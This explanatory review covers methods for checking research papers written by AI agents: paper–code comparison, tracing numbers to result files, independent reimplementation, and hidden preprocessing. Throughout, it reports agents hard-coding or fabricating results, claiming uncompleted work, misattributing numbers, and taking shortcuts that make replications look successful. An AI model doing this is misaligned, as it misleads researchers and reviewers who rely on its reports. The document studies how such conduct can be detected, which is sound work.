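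Code omissions were the easiest type to find and paper omissions the hardest. When the paper names a component, the model can search the code for it. To find a paper omission, the model has to go through the code, most of which no paper would describe, and pick out the steps the paper should have mentioned. This is a serious weakness when checking work done by agents, because hidden preprocessing is a paper omission.

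Two other results suggest that new papers are harder to check. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely too recent to be in their training data. And when given only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they did with both the paper and the code. Summaries in the repositories explain some of this, but the models may also have remembered well-known papers, which wouldn't help them check a paper that an agent had just written.

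### Searching from both sides

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dude* that models miss so much partly because they start from the paper and look for matching code. Their system, Dude, also checks from the code back to the paper, using separate agents for each direction. One agent extracts statements from the paper, and another looks for the code behind each. A third lists notable steps in the code, and a fourth looks for them in the paper.

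Searching both ways produces more false alarms. An agent may read a detail into a vague sentence in the paper and then report that the code lacks it. Dude handles this with up to two rounds of negotiation, in which a paper agent makes the description more exact and a code agent checks again. The code side also tends to report trivial steps, so Dude filters them by their relevance to the paper. For example, storing a network's numbers in eight bits matters in a paper about compressing models, but hardly at all in one about a new classification architecture.

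The results below are for GPT-5.4 on the 92 real cases. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Method | Known discrepancies found | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 54 (58.7%) | 5 | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to search both ways | 59 (64.1%) | 11 | 84.3% |
| Several agents searching both ways, without Dude's safeguards | 69 (75.0%) | 24 | 74.2% |
| Dude | 74 (80.4%) | 5 | 93.7% |

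Dude is a clear improvement, and it used only 7% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the single agent. Its average gain across four underlying models was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points. Not all of the rise from 46.7% to 80.4% is due to its design, because GPT-5.4 on its own already reached 58.7%, and Liu and colleagues used a different model to judge what counted as a match.

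The precision figures exclude valid reports of discrepancies that were not among the 92. Liu and colleagues judged every report on 20 recent conference papers. Dude made 45 valid reports and three invalid ones, while the single agent made 29 valid reports and three invalid ones. Recall on these papers is unknown because nobody knows how many discrepancies they contain.

Liu and colleagues did not test Dude on agent-written papers, so it's also unclear how well it would do on them. ReAgent's static stage, which used the same model as Dude, was wrong about 16 of the 39 repositories it flagged. ReAgent is a different system and was scored on whole repositories, but the gap in precision is large enough to doubt that Dude would be as precise on agent-written papers.

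### Matching numbers to result files

To trace a number, the checker identifies the exact model, dataset, condition and statistic behind it, finds the matching result entry, and compares the two values after rounding. The 92.6% in the regulariser paper should match the mean test accuracy over five seeds with the extra term. If the files hold only the five separate accuracies, the checker averages them.

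Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions to *Into the Unknown* by hand. Forty-five turned out to be settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were "wrong-source", meaning that they appeared in the files only as a value for something else, and six did not appear in the files at all. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so the unsupported share, 53 of 211, is not an error rate. After correcting for the sampling, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are wrong-source.

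One agent reported an error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs, but the matching value, 0.1437, came from a version with a learned encoder. Another presented a baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's. Others reported the result from one seed as the average of three seeds.

Searching for each value anywhere in the agent's files is the obvious way to automate this, but it accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used for testing. A wrong-source number is in the files by definition. An experiment folder also holds so many values that almost any number will match one of them. To show this, the researchers raised reported numbers by seven units in the last digit, so that 0.4583 would become 0.4590. About 88% of these altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

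That figure also weakens the researchers' conclusion that agents mostly misplace real numbers and seldom invent them. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would be expected to match some entry by chance. The researchers found 47 matches, so some of those numbers may well be inventions. The 0.144 looks like a real misplacement, because the matching entry measures the right kind of error. But one agent's figure of 1.57 for the overhead of a quantum circuit matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which is unlikely to be where the agent got it.

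### A checker that uses context

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built uses fixed rules and no language model. It collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and ignores those with only one significant digit. It then searches machine-written result files for entries that round to the same values. It doesn't count the agent's code and notes or large dumps of raw data as evidence.

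For each match, the checker compares the words around the number in the paper (set C) with the words in the entry's label, line and file path (set E):

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words they share. The denominator lowers the score of long, generic entries that share a few words with everything. The best-scoring entry must score at least 0.12.

The reported number must also pass a decoy test. The checker repeats the search with ten false values, made by raising and lowering the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last digit. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy.

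In one example, a paper reported that half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries round to that value. The better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. None of the decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so the checker certifies the reported number.

The other example is the encoder result of 0.1000, whose best match was a configuration setting. That match scores 0.11, just 0.01 below the threshold, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

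The score can also be high for the wrong entry. Suppose the words around 92.6% are "regulariser", "mean", "test" and "accuracy", and the only match is the best seed's result, with the words "regulariser", "seed3", "test" and "accuracy". They share three words out of five, so s = 3 / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67, and the best seed's result passes as the mean. The decoy test might still catch this error. If another seed reached 92.4%, that decoy would match an equally good label, and the checker would not certify the 92.6%.

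Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. It certified only 1.3% of the deliberately altered values, but also only about a third of the traceable numbers. In the submissions that the researchers held out for the final test, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable. An uncertified number therefore needs a person to check it, and is not evidence of misconduct.

A language model recognises more of the traceable numbers but also accepts more of the wrong-source ones. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers and accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source ones. Among the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable. It makes sense to accept numbers automatically when both methods accept them and have a person check the rest, starting with those the model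 rejects.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 whole submissions. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, and argue that the checker finds traceable numbers equally well for all agents. This can't be quite right, because a checker that found only a third of Astra's traceable numbers could not certify three quarters of all Astra's numbers with few mistakes. Part of the gap probably comes from clearer labels in the result files, which are useful but don't make the numbers more accurate.

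A certificate also depends on the result file containing genuine results. Kon and colleagues caught an agent writing fixed precision values into its result files. That agent would easily pass this test because its numbers have a clear source with the right label, and only reading the script would reveal the problem.

### How often agents' papers fail

For *Into the Unknown*, scientists helped write a list of integrity questions for each research problem, such as whether every reported value traces to a log entry. The agents knew in advance what the questions would check. GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission four times with access to the paper, code and logs, and a submission had to pass every question. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed. Among the 114 that failed, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, 68 claimed work that the agent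 had not completed, and two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues report failure rates of 52% for questions about whether the code matched the paper, 38% for questions about tracing numbers, and 1% for questions about hard-coded values. Many of the mismatches are small. One paper reported 400 training epochs (passes through the training data), but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten seeds, but the agent had run nine. Other mismatches matter more, such as a model term that the final simulation never applied.

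The pass mark is strict, since a submission must pass every question. If passing 90% of the questions were enough, 31 submissions would pass instead of 21. All 31 would come from the same three agents: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents would still have no passing submissions.

Astra was also judging its own papers, 11 of which passed. To check its judgments, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the submissions. Claude passed 12 of them, compared with Astra's six, but like Astra it found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents. The pass rate therefore depends a good deal on the judge, though the ranking of the companies may be fairly reliable.

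Differences between agents were just as large among older models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer-science papers in a simple framework called ResearchArena. Two of the researchers checked each paper against its files for results or settings that did not match. The team also compared two kinds of automated review on ICLR's ten-point scale. One reviewer saw only the manuscript, while a panel of the same three agents could also read the code and logs.

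| Agent | Papers with a mismatch (of 39) | Mean score, manuscript only | Mean score, with the files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2 (5%) | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 12 (31%) | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 30 (77%) | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Zhang and colleagues think Codex did well partly because it ran narrow, cautious experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because they judged 82% of Kimi Code's papers to have too little experimental evidence, twice Codex's share. In one Kimi Code paper, the program generated the "measurements" by sampling around target results written into the code.

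Scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points when reviewers had the files, but the files may not be the only reason. The reviewers and their instructions also changed, and the three agents on the panel differed greatly in severity. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69. Isolating the effect of the files would require the same reviewers to score the papers with and without them.

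A reviewer with access to the files may still not use them well. One Claude Code paper on compilers claimed an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The panel was told to compare every number in the tables with the result file and to reject papers whose numbers did not match. It still gave this paper an average of 5.33, well above the 4.60 average for Claude Code's papers and only slightly below the 5.60 from the reviewer that had seen no files.

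## Reimplementing the method from the written description

A reader who compares a paper with its code can report only the conflicts they notice, and both models and human reviewers miss many. Reimplementing the method can expose a conflict that nobody has noticed. For example, if the agent's script computes R over the first hidden layer but the paper specifies the last, a checker who follows the paper will penalise the last layer and may get a gain quite different from 1.2 points. But a different result can have several causes, including the checker's own mistakes.

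### The procedure

Kohler and colleagues' pipeline for social-science papers is a good example to follow because it keeps the checker strictly separate from the original work.

First, a language model reads the whole paper and writes a structured description of the method. This covers the data sources, each cleaning and filtering step, and, for every table, the row and column labels, the regression formula and any restriction on the sample. The model must also follow cross-references. If the paper refers to control variables in an appendix, for example, the description should list them. It is instructed not to infer definitions that the paper doesn't state, because filling gaps with sensible guesses would hide those gaps from the checker.

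Another model picks the data files and looks for the least processed version available, because files that the original team has already cleaned may contain hidden preprocessing. Suppose the checker of the regulariser paper received a folder from which the agent's script had deleted the 300 blurriest test images. The new code would score the same 9,700 images as the old code, and nobody would notice the deletion.

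The next step is to remove the results from the extracted description, including every coefficient, standard error and significance star, and any wording about the direction or size of an effect. Each results table becomes a template with labels and empty cells. In early versions of the system, agents could see the results and often copied them. An agent could also keep revising its code until the published number appeared, which is harder to detect. If a description leaves five choices open, with two options each, the code has 32 possible versions, and one of them may give 92.6% by luck or because it repeats the original error. Sample sizes stay in the description because they reveal little about the result, and a checker who ends up with more observations than the paper reports knows that a filter is missing.

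The agent that writes the new code works in a folder with only the description, the templates and the data. It can't see the original code, because anyone who has read that code will tend to fill gaps in the description the way the code does, perhaps without realising it. It also has no web search, which it could use to look up the paper. The original files remained elsewhere on the same machine, so Kohler and colleagues also audited the runs. A program searched each log for forbidden file paths and web addresses, and a language model also reviewed the logs. The researchers inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which the agent had accessed forbidden material. A separate audit for results typed directly into the scripts flagged 37 of 336 runs to some degree. These runs had a lower average grade than the clean ones, so typed-in results probably did not inflate the scores.

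These barriers can't block what a model memorized in training. To test for this, the researchers compared five papers from before the models' training cutoff with five from after it. They found no significant difference, though ten papers are too few to rule out a moderate one. If the checker runs on the same model as the author, the barriers also can't stop it from filling a gap with the same wrong guess.

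The agent then writes and runs one script per table. Where the description is incomplete, the agent may make a reasonable assumption but must note it in a comment. These comments are worth keeping because they list what the paper did not specify.

Finally, a program compares each new number with the original and gives it a grade:

| Grade | Difference from the published number |
| --- | --- |
| A | under 2% |
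| B | 2% to 20% |
| C | 20% to 40% |
| D | 40% to 60% |
| E | 60% or more, or the opposite sign |
| F | no number produced |

Published values very close to zero have limits on the absolute difference instead, since a tiny difference from 0.0001 can be a huge percentage. A table's grade is the average of its cells' grades, excluding Fs.

This works reasonably well for regression coefficients, because the coefficient is usually the effect the paper is about. It would work badly for the regulariser paper. Suppose the new code gave 91.4% both with and without the regulariser. That is within 1.3% of the reported 92.6%, so the cell would get an A, even though the regulariser had done nothing. The gain would be 0 instead of 1.2 points, which would get an E. A checker should therefore grade the quantity the claim is about.

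### Forty-eight papers that had already passed a rerun

Kohler and colleagues took their 48 papers from the Institute for Replication, which coordinates researchers who rerun published social-science studies. People there had already run the code for every paper and classed the results as fully reproducible. Any conflict between paper and code that the reimplementations exposed had therefore remained after a successful rerun.

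The papers contain 222 tables with 14,214 filled cells, of which 5,149 are regression coefficients. The researchers tested seven combinations of four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5) and four scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent).

The new coefficients had the same sign as the originals in 78% to 91% of cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. GPT-5.4 produced both the lowest figure, in mini-SWE-agent, and the highest, in OpenCode, so the scaffold matters a lot. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations, which may explain much of its lead.

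These percentages leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best combination produced 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it got the right sign for about 74% of the total.

Kohler and colleagues also counted how many new coefficients fell within the original's 95% confidence interval, which was over half for the worst combination and over 80% for the best. This test is lenient because a confidence interval allows for variation between samples, but the agents had the same sample as the original study, so correct code should usually match almost exactly. For a coefficient of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, the interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09, so a reimplementation that found no effect would pass. By a stricter standard, the strongest combinations reproduced a little over 40% of coefficients almost exactly. They earned an A on more than a fifth of the tables and at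 least a B on more than 60%.

Some of the failures were unrelated to the method. The researchers checked informally and found that most of the very large differences came from mismatched units, such as a paper that reported dollars when the dataset was in cents.

To see how much results vary between runs, they ran Claude Code and Codex with GPT-5.4 three times each on 20 of the papers. More than 80% of tables moved by at most one grade. Individual coefficients were much less stable, and about half differed significantly between runs. A single reimplementation is weak evidence about any particular number, so it makes sense to run several. If five attempts at the regulariser paper give five very different gains, the description probably leaves something important unspecified. If all five find a gain near 0.1, the reported 1.2 looks doubtful.

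### Who was at fault when the numbers differed

To explain the failures, GPT-5.4 compared the original code with the new code and described each difference that could account for the wrong cells. For each difference, a language model then judged whether the paper had failed to describe what its code did, the extraction had dropped something from the paper, the agent had ignored the description, or the data had been absent. It assigned a specific cause to over three quarters of the differences. The most common cause was that the paper omitted or contradicted something in its own code. Agent errors came second, and for the strongest agents they were a fairly small part of the total.

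Kohler and colleagues give three examples in which the paper left something out and two agents guessed differently:

| What the paper left out | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | OpenCode (GPT-5.4) | Original code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the number that stands for Democrats in the data | 100 (grade C) | 200 (grade B) | 200 |
| the codes that indicate support for Democrats | A1 and A2 (grade D) | A4 and A5 (grade B) | A4 and A5 |
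| the type of F-statistic | the software library's ready-made one (grade D) | Kleibergen–Paap (grade B) | Kleibergen–Paap |

An instrument is a variable that researchers use to isolate a causal effect, and the F-statistic in the last row measures how strongly it predicts the supposed cause. Several versions of the F-statistic exist, and they can give quite different values for the same regression. The original Stata code reported one version, and the Python library that Claude Code used reported another.

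None of these omissions is a serious fault in a paper. The number that stands for a party belongs in the dataset's documentation, and few authors would print it. But a wrong guess can make the reimplementation measure support for the wrong party, and rerunning the supplied code would not have revealed the omission. The examples also show that the number of gaps a reimplementation finds depends on the agent. OpenCode guessed right each time, so these gaps caused no errors in its tables.

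The ranking of causes is less certain than it looks, because a language model made the attributions and the researchers do not report checking them against human judgments. The model's instructions also favoured the agents, because they did not allow it to attribute a bad choice to the agent if the description said nothing about that detail. One published example suggests that the labels are also inconsistent. For a table in a political-science paper, several agents working from the same description replaced a specialised procedure for separating direct from indirect effects with something simpler. The model labelled Claude Code's substitution as contradicting its instructions, but attributed much the same substitution by Codex and mini-SWE-agent to an omission in the paper.

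### Earlier attempts by hand

Researchers tried reimplementing methods from papers long before agents could do it. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. The attempts succeeded for 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff excluded any paper whose code he saw before an attempt had succeeded, because the attempt was no longer independent.

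To succeed, the new code had to confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims. For very large improvements, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a method reported as 700 times faster could pass at 300 times. When a paper compared its method with others, about 90% of the new method's rankings had to hold. Coming within 10% of the reported numbers was a test of last resort. This test would be useless for the regulariser paper, since any accuracy above 83.4% would pass.

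Whether the authors had released code did not significantly predict success (p = 0.213). The study therefore found no clear sign that authors who release code also write papers that are easier to implement. It did not test whether code is useful to a checker, because Raff never used it. Success was more closely associated with the paper itself, including whether it specified its hyperparameters and how readable it was. The readability result is partly circular, because Raff measured readability by how many times he had to read the paper to get a mostly complete implementation.

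Another strong predictor was whether the authors replied to questions by email. The nearest equivalent for an agent-written paper is the agent's log, but a checker who read it would lose the independence that reimplementation depends on.

Raff chose papers on topics of personal interest, so the 63.5% is not an estimate for machine learning as a whole. The other 93 papers were not necessarily wrong, since an attempt could also fail because the paper left out a crucial detail or because the implementer made a mistake that nobody found.

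### Withholding only part of the code

A checker can also keep most of the original code and rewrite only some of it. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test agents on tasks between a rerun and a full reimplementation. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the repositories of four machine-learning papers whose results others had already replicated. The researchers deleted the contents of one to five functions, removed all numerical results from the paper's text, and asked an agent to fill in the missing code and run the experiments. The agent passed only if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced.

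Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one missing function and 9.6% of those with two. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 35.3% to 8.5%. With five missing, most models passed almost none.

Most of the fall is what one would expect if the agent's chances on each function were independent. An agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13.3% of the time (0.365²), not far above the actual 9.6%. By the same arithmetic, even an agent that gets each function right 95% of the time would complete a 20-function reimplementation without a mistake only 36% of the time. So a mismatch from a long reimplementation is often caused by the checker's own errors, even when the checker is good.

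AutoExperiment also shows why a partial reimplementation is a weaker test of the paper. With one function missing, GPT-4o did fairly well without the paper, presumably because the surrounding code indicated what the function had to do. The text mattered more as Kim and colleagues removed more functions. A checker who leaves most of the code in place may therefore reconstruct the missing part from that code and learn little about whether the description is correct. Any hidden preprocessing in the remaining code also remains. A partial reimplementation is still useful when the claim depends on one component. For the regulariser paper, a checker could delete just the function that computes R and have someone rewrite it from the formula.

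### Reimplementing whole machine-learning papers

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write all the code for 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could use the web, but not the original authors' code or anyone else's replication. A monitor searched the logs for forbidden web addresses, which led to 10 of 646 runs being disqualified. When an agent finished, the researchers ran its code on a fresh machine to distinguish new results from files the agent had left behind.

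A language model then graded each attempt against criteria written with the paper's authors, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. Some criteria required a matching result, but others gave credit for code that looked correct or for an experiment that ran, so a score is not the percentage of results reproduced. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, based on the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers.

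The original authors also wrote clarifications for each paper, which the agents received. This makes sense for testing agents fairly, but it defeats the purpose of testing a paper, because the clarifications fill the gaps that the check is supposed to expose.

PaperBench is still in use, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on a ten-paper subset. But its 2025 scores come from models that are now very old, and newer benchmarks better show how hard the task remains. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of agent and model on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%), and 71 of the tasks were not fully reproduced by any combination. Agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but did worst at validating the results. A high partial score is therefore weak evidence that a reimplementation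 has tested the paper's claim.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared papers by what their authors had released. It took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and chose one result from each for AI agents to reproduce. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and weights were available, 27% when the weights were missing, and 15% when there was no code. The gap between 41% and 15% is not purely the effect of missing code, because each group contains different papers, and authors who release nothing may also write less complete descriptions. The four models tested were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. None is among the strongest now available, so the best current agents would probably do much better.

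The agents in RECLAIM could read the whole paper, including its results. To catch copying, Salunkhe and colleagues had another model trace each reported value to the run that produced it, and a copied number scored zero. The agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Hiding the results has the drawback that agents can't make such checks.

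A reasonable compromise is to hide only the result being checked. The checker of the regulariser paper could see the baseline's 91.4% and use it to find bugs in the data loading and training code before adding R. However, the checker might adjust the code until the baseline matches, and so reproduce an error that affects both conditions. Revealing the baseline only after the code is written, and recording every later change, would reduce that risk.

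### Scaling the experiment down

Many experiments are too large for a checker to repeat in full. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) presents Replica, a set of 310 tasks designed around this problem. Each task removes one figure from a well-known paper and gives an agent one hour on a seventh of a high-end graphics processor to recreate it from new experiments. If the original experiment is too large for those limits, the agent has to run the most faithful smaller version it can and explain what it changed.

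A language model judges each attempt, because a percentage difference from the original figure would make little sense here. The criteria are how closely the agent's figure resembles the original, whether the results support the claim, whether the code implements the method, how well the agent used its budget, and whether it cheated.

The researchers used these scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that plans the experiments and delegates the coding to Codex with GPT-5.5. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on, which came from machine-learning papers, and on 60% of the tasks from papers that apply AI to science, which it had not trained on. Part of this lead may reflect the judge's preferences, because the training rewarded whatever the judge scored highly.

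The best examples of Faraday's advantage are cases where the other agents took shortcuts. One figure showed whether the skills that Voyager, an AI agent, learns through exploration help it with new tasks. Claude gave its version a library that already included the skills for the target tasks. Another figure showed networks that had learned to produce a rhythmic signal. Codex chose starting weights and extra training terms that pushed the network toward that signal, then picked a favourable checkpoint. Either attempt can produce a convincing figure without testing the claim, so a checker should read the new code as critically as the original.

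Scaling down also makes the verdict more subjective. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts at ten tasks, chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed on them. The experts' rankings correlated only weakly with each other (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement) and even less with the judge's (0.19). One author of an original paper thought the problem Faraday selected for its smaller experiment was probably too easy.

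For the regulariser paper, suppose the checker trains a smaller network on a tenth of the images. The accuracy will no longer be comparable with 92.6%, so the checker can only test whether the regulariser still helps, and either result would be weak evidence about the original claim. Regularisers often help most when data are scarce, so the small experiment might show a gain even if the full one had none. If it shows no gain, the reason may be that the smaller network was less prone to fitting quirks of the training images. Changing the network and the amount of data also moves the check some way toward a conceptual replication. Falck and colleagues are rightly cautious about failures for this reason. They are confident that several of the results Faraday failed to replicate were sound, and they do not treat any of its failures as evidence against the original paper.

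Testing the regulariser on one dataset instead of five saves computing time and leaves the remaining comparison intact. Stopping the training early also saves time, but it may remove the effect altogether. Salunkhe and colleagues use the smallest experiment in the paper that still supports its main claim. This gives them a published number to compare with, but it only works if the paper contains a small enough experiment.

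If the paper gives no result at the reduced scale, a second person can run the supplied code at that scale. Kim and colleagues did something similar in AutoExperiment, where they shortened some of the training runs and compared the agents' results with the output of the original code rather than the numbers in the paper. In the regulariser case, one person would run the agent's scripts with the small network and a tenth of the images, while another wrote new code from the description for the same setting. The two gains should match within the tolerance. A mismatch would suggest that the code and the description differ, or that the new code has a bug. Either way, only a full-scale run could show whether 92.6% was right.

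## Hidden preprocessing and choices the paper does not state

A reported result may depend on preprocessing or other choices that the paper does not state. Rerunning the supplied code repeats those choices, but an agent working from the text alone may not make the same ones. Its reimplementation can then fail to reproduce the result even if the agent made no mistake and the paper contains no false statement.

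### A description as a set of programs

A program is an admissible implementation of a paper's description if a competent reader could write it without contradicting the text. Admissible implementations can give different scores on the same data. The supplied code is one of them, provided that it matches the description, and rerunning it gives only that program's score. A reimplementation gives the score of another, and several independent reimplementations show how widely the scores vary.

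Unlike code that contradicts the paper, hidden preprocessing is consistent with the text, because a paper that never mentions dropping images doesn't rule it out. But hardly any reader would think of dropping the 300 blurriest test images, so reimplementations would almost never include that step. When the paper leaves a necessary choice unstated, every implementer has to pick something. For example, anyone who trains the image classifier must scale the pixel values somehow, so different reimplementations will probably try different options.

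A hidden step such as dropping the blurry images can create an apparent gain. At 91.4% accuracy, the network without the regulariser gets 860 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Suppose 120 of those errors are among the 300 blurriest images. Dropping the 300 leaves 740 errors in 9,700 images, which raises the accuracy to 92.4%. If the script drops the images in both conditions, both accuracies rise and the gain from the regulariser changes little. If it drops them only when scoring the regularised networks, a regulariser with no effect would appear to raise accuracy by about one point.

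### The best of eight variants

Unstated choices are more harmful when an agent tries several options and reports the best. Suppose the regulariser paper does not state three choices: how to scale the pixels, whether R uses the activations before or after the layer's nonlinear function, and whether the penalty applies from the start of training or only after a warm-up. With two options for each, eight different programs fit the description.

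Suppose also that the regulariser adds 0.5 points on average across the eight programs. The individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.5 points because some programs happen to suit these images better than others, though none is better in general.

The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.42 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points. An agent that runs all eight programs and picks the best will therefore report a gain of about 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 points, the figure in the abstract.

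Rerunning the supplied code gives a gain of 1.2 again. New random seeds won't change this if the gain comes from how well the program suits the images. A reimplementer who makes the three choices the paper leaves open at random has a one in eight chance of matching the agent's program. The other seven programs have an average gain of about 0.4, so a typical reimplementation produces about a third of the reported gain.

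The extra gain grows slowly with the number of programs tried. It would be about 0.3 points for two programs, 1.0 for 32 and 1.25 for 100. The agent can produce a similar effect without intending to deceive, if it keeps adjusting the code until the result looks good and then writes up the last version. Only its logs would show the versions it discarded.

One low reimplementation does not prove that the agent selected its result. Even if the agent had picked one program at random, its gain and a reimplementer's would differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.7 points. The average of five reimplementations has a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to show that the typical gain is closer to 0.5 than to 1.2, whether or not the agent selected its result.

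### Three cases from machine learning

Human researchers had this problem long before AI scientists did. The best-known case is probably PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. PPO refined an earlier algorithm, TRPO. Both limit how far each update can change the program's behaviour, and many researchers believed PPO did better because of its new way of doing this, called clipping.

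Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other techniques in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. For example, the code rescales the rewards and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. The researchers trained both algorithms with and without such techniques on three simulated walking tasks. Their average rewards give these leads for PPO:

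| PPO's lead over TRPO | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only PPO has the extra techniques | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Both have them | 242 | 47 | −224 |
| Neither has them | −56 | 99 | 88 |

On Hopper, PPO scored 2,513 and TRPO scored 2,043. Giving TRPO the extra techniques in PPO's standard code removes nine tenths of that lead and puts TRPO ahead on Humanoid. Someone who implemented only the core algorithm from the PPO paper would have scored about 2,142 on Hopper, 15% below the standard code. Rerunning the standard code would have confirmed the higher score, and readers would still have attributed it to clipping.

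*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar finding by Musgrave and colleagues about metric learning, where a network learns to judge how alike two items are. Papers in that field had changed the optimiser or added new layers along with the proposed method, which made the method's effect look larger than it was.

In image generation, the hidden choice was how to resize the images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. The scoring script first resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels, and software libraries do this differently. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) got an FID of 2.98 for one generator's faces when they resized the real and generated faces with the same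 high-quality function. The FID was 7.45 when they resized only the generated faces with the function from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Recent methods usually differed by less than 1 point on this dataset, so the choice of library could easily affect the score more than the choice of method.

This mismatch can happen when one group shares precomputed features for the real images and another group processes its own images with different software. Using PyTorch's function for both sets gave 2.75, close to 2.98, so the score got worse almost entirely because the two sets were treated differently, as in the PPO comparison. A hidden step can also improve a score without improving the generator. Compressing the generated images as JPEGs lowered the FID from 4.00 to 3.48 for a generator trained on photographs of churches that had been stored as JPEGs.

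BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its short word sequences also appear in a human reference translation. The scoring script first has to split the texts into words, and it can treat punctuation and compound words in several ways. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations for twelve language pairs under three word-splitting schemes. The scores for the same translations differed by about 1.0 point on average and by as much as 1.8, more than the improvement many papers claimed. Switching from a common scheme to the official one raised the German-to-English score from 31.2 to 33.0 but lowered the English-to-Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0, so no fixed correction could make scores from different papers comparable.

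Post then looked up the scoring settings of seven influential papers and found them unclear for four. Another team had split compound words before scoring, and mentioned this on a web page but not in its paper.

Working code may even delay the discovery of such problems. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, give the example of word2vec, a popular method for representing words as vectors. The code carries out different steps from those the paper describes, but nobody documented this publicly for six years, because everyone used the released code or translations of it. Raff and Farris argue that without the code, other researchers would have had to reimplement the method, and their failures would have forced word2vec's authors to correct the description. That's plausible for word2vec, but Raff and Farris admit they lack good evidence for the general claim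 and aren't sure how to test it.

### Scoring language models

Researchers who evaluate language models now face much the same problem as those who used BLEU. A model may write several paragraphs before giving its one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, and a script has to find the letter. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that scores for one fixed set of model outputs ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%, depending on which of three extraction rules was used.

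The prompt's format matters too. The same work tested Qwen3-14B, an open model, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Three set-ups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It put the question in a chat template and looked for the answer letter only at the first position of the reply, where the model did not reliably put it. Most researchers would suspect an error if they saw 21.1%, but they could take 54.59% for the score of a mediocre model.

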